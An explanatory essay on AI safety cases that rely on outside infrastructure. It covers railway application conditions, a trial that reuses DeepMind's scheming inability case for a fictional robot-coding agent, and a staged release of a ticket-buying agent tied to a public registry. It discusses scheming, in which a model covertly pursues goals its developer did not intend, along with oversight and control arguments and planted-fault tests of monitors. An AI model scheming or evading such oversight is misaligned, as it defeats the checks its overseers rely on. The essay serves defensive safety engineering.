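Companies that make parts for other companies' products also rely on things they don't control. They handle this with application conditions, which work when the part's user controls what the condition describes. The developer of an AI agent can tell its customers that a public registry must exist for the agent to be safe, but the customers can't create the registry either. Somebody then has to change the claim, the system or the release date.

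### Conditions that travel with a part

A supplier often designs a car part before it knows which car the part will go into. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, calls such a part a Safety Element out of Context, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* gives guidance on developing one. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier replaces the missing information with justified assumptions about the car, for example about timing. The supplier then works out the part's safety requirements from these assumptions and passes the conditions on as "assumptions of use".

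Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, the conditions go into a safety manual. Railway engineers call them safety-related application conditions. CENELEC's *prEN 50129* (2024), a draft of the European standard for railway signalling, has a section on managing them. The final version, BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026), also covers cases in which one safety case depends on another. The standard is meant to let a railway authority accept a generic product that another authority has already assessed, but each installation still needs its own safety case.

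Suppose a company makes a signalling computer that is reliable only below 40 °C. The condition passes from maker to user like this:

1. The maker shows that the computer is safe if the equipment room stays below 40 °C, and writes the limit into its application conditions.
2. The company that installs the computer fits a cooling system and shows that it is powerful enough.
3. The installer can't guarantee that the cooling will still work in ten years, so it gives the railway a condition of its own, a monthly inspection.
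4. The railway carries out the inspections and keeps the records.

Each company either meets a condition or passes it on, and the last company in the chain has to meet any that remain. If the railway can't keep the room cool, it can't rely on the maker's safety case. The duty also applies again whenever the system changes. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022) requires a risk assessment for every addition or modification to a railway system, however small.

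Public roads have no such chain. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), by MISRA, a consortium of carmakers, suppliers, consultancies and academics, splits the claim that road travel is safe into claims about the vehicle, its occupants and the road network. All three can appear true while the overall claim is false, because a carmaker may have assumed something untrue about the roads. No single organisation is responsible for checking these assumptions, and MISRA does not know how many of them hold in practice. It doubts that carmakers and road operators would consider contracts with each other worth the effort. It would like each of them to publish its main assumptions, but thinks this is unlikely in such a secretive and competitive industry.

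### A safety case that could not be reused

In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues described what happened when they tried to reuse an AI developer's safety case as the safety case for a component. They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Google DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind presented it as an inability argument, which rests on what the model can't do. In outline, the argument runs:

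1. People who work under a company's ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do.
2. An AI under similar oversight would need the same stealth, as well as a basic awareness of its own situation.
3. Tests indicate that the model does not have both.
4. Therefore the model can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The first step depends on oversight, because even a model with modest stealth might do great damage in a company where nobody checks the model's work. Barrett and colleagues conclude that this was really a control argument, one that relies on safeguards around the model. RobotCorp would buy the model without Google's oversight, so a safeguard that Google controls is a missing dependency for RobotCorp.

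The case had other limits as a component. It covered only deployment inside Google and left several known doubts unresolved. It also concerned only severe harm, for which Barrett's threshold was $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, an April review of the same case, had already noted the confusion between inability and control. It also found that DeepMind had not adequately specified what the oversight consisted of in practice. Stephen Barrett led both projects, so the August trial does not independently confirm the April review.

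RobotCorp's team marked the assumption about oversight as withdrawn but left it in the document so that later readers could see what had changed. They reasoned that the assumption gave the case no protection because no measurement could show it to be wrong. They replaced it with a testable claim that RobotCorp's own checks will catch a stated share of the harmful changes that testers plant in the code.

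The new top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team allotted half of that risk to human malice and split the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. They noted that nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000 figure. They had also gathered none of the evidence for the new checks, so they changed the decision the case was meant to support. RobotCorp's head of product development would decide whether to fund the missing safeguards, and the deployment decision would come later.

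Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply component safety cases, as suppliers in other safety-critical industries do. A component case would state the conditions under which its claim holds and what the customer must do to meet them. It would also describe the known ways the model can fail or be attacked, and tie test results to a particular version so that customers know when the results are out of date. A true inability case would suit customers best because it would assume nothing about their oversight. But the team expects such arguments to stop working for the most capable models, and knows of no published case showing that a model is safe in any setting because its goals are sound. Customers therefore have to design their own safeguards and prove that they work.

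In the trial, four people played roles over 12 weeks. It is good evidence that DeepMind's case doesn't transfer to a customer, because that follows from the argument itself, but it can't show how much a real company would have to spend on a replacement.

### Changing the argument or the system

A developer whose safety case needs infrastructure that is missing has six choices:

1. Claim no credit for it.
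2. Replace it with something the developer controls.
3. Restrict use to places where it exists.
4. Delay release until measurements show that it has arrived.
5. Build it.
6. Accept the gap openly, for a limited time.

It makes sense to consider these options in this order, because claiming no credit shows how large the gap is, while accepting the gap leaves other people exposed to it. Many decisions will combine several options.

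To claim no credit, the author rewrites the argument as if the infrastructure will never exist, as American nuclear regulators did for one scenario in their 2014 waste rule. If the claim still holds, nobody has to forecast when the infrastructure will arrive, and having it would only add safety margin. But a case can still rely on something it claims no credit for. DeepMind's case was supposed to be about the model's abilities, but it also relied on Google's oversight through a premise about human employees. A reviewer should therefore check the assumptions and definitions as well as the list of safeguards.

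If the claim fails without the infrastructure, the developer can look for a substitute. Waymo relies on its cars' own sensors instead of radio messages from other cars. RobotCorp's draft case relies partly on physical limits built into the robots, which work whatever the software does. The developer can test and fix a substitute without anyone's permission. However, a substitute can have its own dependency, as Waymo found when a blackout produced more requests than its remote staff could answer. It also needs as much evidence as any other safeguard. RobotCorp's team replaced one assumption with a page of claims, none of which has test results yet.

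Restricting use narrows the claim to one that existing infrastructure can support. The developer can start straight away, and people outside the boundary are not exposed. The boundary has to be physical or built into the software, because people ignore written rules. In RobotCorp's case, a rule barred the coding agent from the safety documents, and the team listed the lack of any mechanism to enforce it as an open doubt. A developer will face commercial pressure to widen the boundary. Under the railway agency's principle, each extension would count as a change and need its own risk assessment. No boundary is possible for a model whose weights anyone can download.

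### Waiting for the infrastructure, or building it

A developer can also hold back a system until someone confirms by measurement that the infrastructure works at the required coverage, rather than trusting an announcement or a timetable. Before anyone knows the result, the developer should specify what will be measured, what threshold it must meet and who will check it. Otherwise a company that is losing money while it waits can decide that a pilot project counts as the required infrastructure. Coverage can also fall after release, so the measurements have to continue.

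If the infrastructure is never built, waiting for it deprives the public of whatever good the system would have done, and people may turn to a more dangerous product. A release condition should therefore include a date on which the developer stops waiting and considers other options.

A developer that builds the infrastructure itself has some control over when it is ready. This works best where one organisation also controls everyone who has to use the infrastructure, as in a delivery depot. In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) analyse a design in which empty vans drive themselves between washing, charging and loading bays. Sensors cover the whole depot floor, and a central computer plans every van's path and sends each van updates ten times a second. The system checks the application conditions at entry, by confirming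 that each van meets all the vehicle requirements before it joins.

Unlike cars on public roads, every automated van in the depot has a radio, so coverage is complete on the first day. The sensors also track people on foot and vehicles driven by staff. Similar systems already guide vehicles at four BMW plants in Europe, and Volkswagen's logistics company has used one in Emden, Germany.

As a fallback for a lost connection, the van stops if updates stop coming or arrive more than three seconds late. Each van also has its own obstacle detection and emergency brakes. The three-second limit is based on a calculation that a van at 15 miles per hour travels 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own sensors. But 15 miles per hour is about 6.7 metres per second, so the van would travel 20 metres before it began to brake. To stay within 10 metres, it would have to react within about 1.5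 seconds or keep below about 7.5 miles per hour, and both limits would be lower once braking distance is included. The van's own obstacle detection may still prevent a collision, but a reviewer should record the error as a defeater. The depot's owner can correct it by changing one setting, because the owner controls both the vans and the network.

Pandey and colleagues also show that restricting how vans are used lowers the safety requirements on the infrastructure. ISO 26262 rates hazards from QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough, up through levels A to D. The depot's sensors need only QM if vans stay below 10 miles per hour and people are kept out of their area, but level C if vans drive at up to 25 miles per hour and people walk freely. They recommend starting with slow vans in a closed area and extending use in stages. They analysed a prototype on paper and have not yet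 tested it.

A company that builds shared infrastructure for the public has a harder task, because it can write the software for an agent registry and run the servers, but it can't make thousands of websites connect to it. It would also receive complaints about its own agents, so it would have a reason to make complaining difficult. An independent operator would reduce that conflict of interest but give the company less control over the date.

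### Accepting the gap in writing

If a risk remains after the other choices, a developer can accept it openly. According to the April review, somebody should assess the risk from each remaining doubt, tell the people concerned and formally accept the risk. DeepMind listed important doubts about its own case but still expected it to hold for the near future. It did not estimate the risks from those doubts or explain why they were acceptable.

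Any acceptance of the risk needs an owner, an expiry date and a trigger for withdrawal. The owner should be a named person with the authority to stop the system, because a risk that belongs to a committee is easy to forget. The expiry date means someone has to justify continuing. Without one, an exception meant to last three months can stay in force for years because nobody has to do anything to keep it.

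The trigger is an event that ends the permission early. AI products need one because they change so quickly. The review points out that developers are deliberately improving skills, such as planning, that would undermine DeepMind's claim. It says the safety case should state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. RobotCorp's case expires after three months and covers only tested combinations of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only suggest code until the new combination passes the tests.

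Some triggers have to work automatically. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when a faulty software update sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. At that rate, about $10 million a minute, RobotCorp would exceed its limit before people could meet to decide what to do.

Short expiry dates also conflict with thorough review. The April review took six people about one day a week for three months, so a case that expired after three months would lapse just as such a review finished. Reviewers could examine the whole argument once and then, at each renewal, check only the conditions and whatever had changed. However, many small changes could add up to a system that nobody has reviewed as a whole.

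Openly accepting a gap is more honest than hiding it, but it doesn't protect anyone, and the person who signs off on the risk is rarely the one harmed. Accepting the gap therefore suits small, reversible harms that the developer can pay for, but it is a poor way to handle a possible catastrophe.

### A ticket agent and a registry with 10 percent coverage

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that buys museum and theatre tickets on 20,000 websites. When a venue changes its order form, the agent sometimes misreads a new box and claims a discount the customer is not entitled to. The company's logs show only that the purchase went through, and customers have no reason to complain. The venue loses the money and is best placed to notice the error.

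A new public registry lets a venue look up the agent's identifier and report the problem to the company. So far 10 percent of the websites, or 2,000, have connected to it. The agent places at most ten orders an hour on each site, and the company has decided that no fault may cause more than 20 wrong orders. The first draft of its safety case contains this claim:

> Websites can identify the agent through a public registry and report mistakes, so the company can stop a faulty agent before it causes serious harm.

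The claim is weak because it does not mention that 18,000 websites can't use the registry. It also leaves out how quickly reports arrive and what counts as serious harm.

The company first removes the registry from the argument. Its staff check a sample of orders once a day, so a fault could last 24 hours and cause 240 wrong orders, twelve times the limit. The registry is therefore an essential dependency. The company considers replacing it with more frequent checks, but to find a fault within two hours, staff would have to check an order on every site twelve times a day. These 240,000 daily checks would cost more than the agent earns.

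Restricting use is more practical. On the 18,000 unconnected websites, the agent can find tickets and give the customer a link, and the customer fills in the form. The agent then can't claim a false discount there. The company rewrites the claim:

> From 1 February to 30 April 2027, version 1.0 of the agent will buy tickets only on websites connected to the registry, and only while venue staff are on duty to report mistakes. On at least 99 percent of these websites, a fault will cause no more than 20 wrong orders before the company stops the agent.

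At ten orders an hour, the company has two hours to stop a fault. It allows 90 minutes for the venue to notice and report the fault and 10 minutes to suspend the agent, by which time the agent would have placed about 17 wrong orders. The agent also contacts the registry every 10 minutes and stops buying if it gets no reply, much as the delivery van stops when it loses its connection.

The company must have four pieces of evidence before release:

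- In an attempt to make the agent buy tickets on unconnected websites, the company's software blocks every order.
- Order records from trials confirm that the agent never exceeds ten orders an hour on one site.
- When testers disconnect the registry, all purchases stop within 10 minutes.
- In unannounced drills at 300 randomly chosen venues, whose managers have agreed to take part, staff report a false discount and the company stops the agent within 100 minutes every time.

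The drills matter most, because a message can go unread even when the technology works, as the false tip in Philadelphia did. The number of drills comes from a short calculation. If 1 percent of the venues would fail, the chance that 300 chosen at random would all pass is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percent. If all 300 pass, the company can therefore be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of venues would fail.

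Up to 20 of the 2,000 venues might still be unable to stop a fault in time, and the company does not know which ones. It accepts this gap, tells every connected venue about it and promises to repay any discount that the agent wrongly claims. The head of product safety signs the acceptance and can suspend the agent without asking anyone.

The review date is 15 April 2027. If nobody has renewed the claim by 30 April, the agent goes back to providing only links on every site. It goes back sooner if a fault causes more than 20 wrong orders, or if the company changes the model, its tools or its permissions. The company will therefore release the agent on the 2,000 connected websites on 1 February if all the evidence is ready, and offer only links everywhere if it isn't. The safety case doesn't rely on websites that may connect later, but the company can add each one after it has connected and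 passed its own drill.

### Does use have to come first?

Some developers will object that a rule that holds back the product also holds back the infrastructure, because nobody builds infrastructure for a product that doesn't exist. The objection has some force. American V2X had the same chicken-or-egg problem, and a museum has little reason to connect to an agent registry if no agents buy its tickets.

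The objection supports some use before the infrastructure is complete, but not necessarily use everywhere. A venue's incentives depend on how the company releases the agent. Suppose connecting to the registry costs a venue $400 a year and provides protection worth $100 a year. The agent's sales would bring in $1,000 a year, or $500 if customers have to follow a link and fill in the form themselves. Suppose also that one website in a hundred has a fault each year.

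| In the first year | Full release | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Websites where the agent buys tickets | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Faults | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong orders, if the registry works where it exists | Up to about 43,500 | Up to about 340 |
| What an unconnected venue gains by connecting | $100 | $600 |
| Does it connect, at a cost of $400? | No | Yes |

With a full release, a venue gets the agent's sales whether or not it connects, so connecting brings only the $100 of protection. With a staged release, connecting also brings $500 in sales. In this example, a staged release therefore gives venues a reason to build the infrastructure that a full release does not. Even when all 20,000 websites have connected, 200 faults a year would cause at most about 3,400 wrong orders, less than a tenth of the number under full release.

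Web encryption grew in a similar way, as Chrome set stricter standards for websites while adoption rose. But widespread use of a technology doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the infrastructure it needs. The United States has many nuclear power plants but no permanent repository for their spent fuel.

Staged release requires a place where the infrastructure can be complete on a small scale. For radio links, a closed depot meets this requirement, but a few equipped cars scattered across a country do not. Staged release also requires a product the developer can hold back, which rules out downloadable models.

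The developer must have something to offer as well. If the agent would bring a venue only $200 a year in sales, the venue would not pay $400 a year to connect. The same problem arises if a competitor releases an agent that buys tickets everywhere, because venues then get most of the sales without connecting. The company could ask for a law that applies to its competitors too, or pay the venues to connect. Covering the $200 shortfall for 18,000 websites would cost at least $3.6 million a year. If the company can't afford that and no law is coming, the agent should keep buying tickets only on the 2,000 websites where somebody can report its mistakes.
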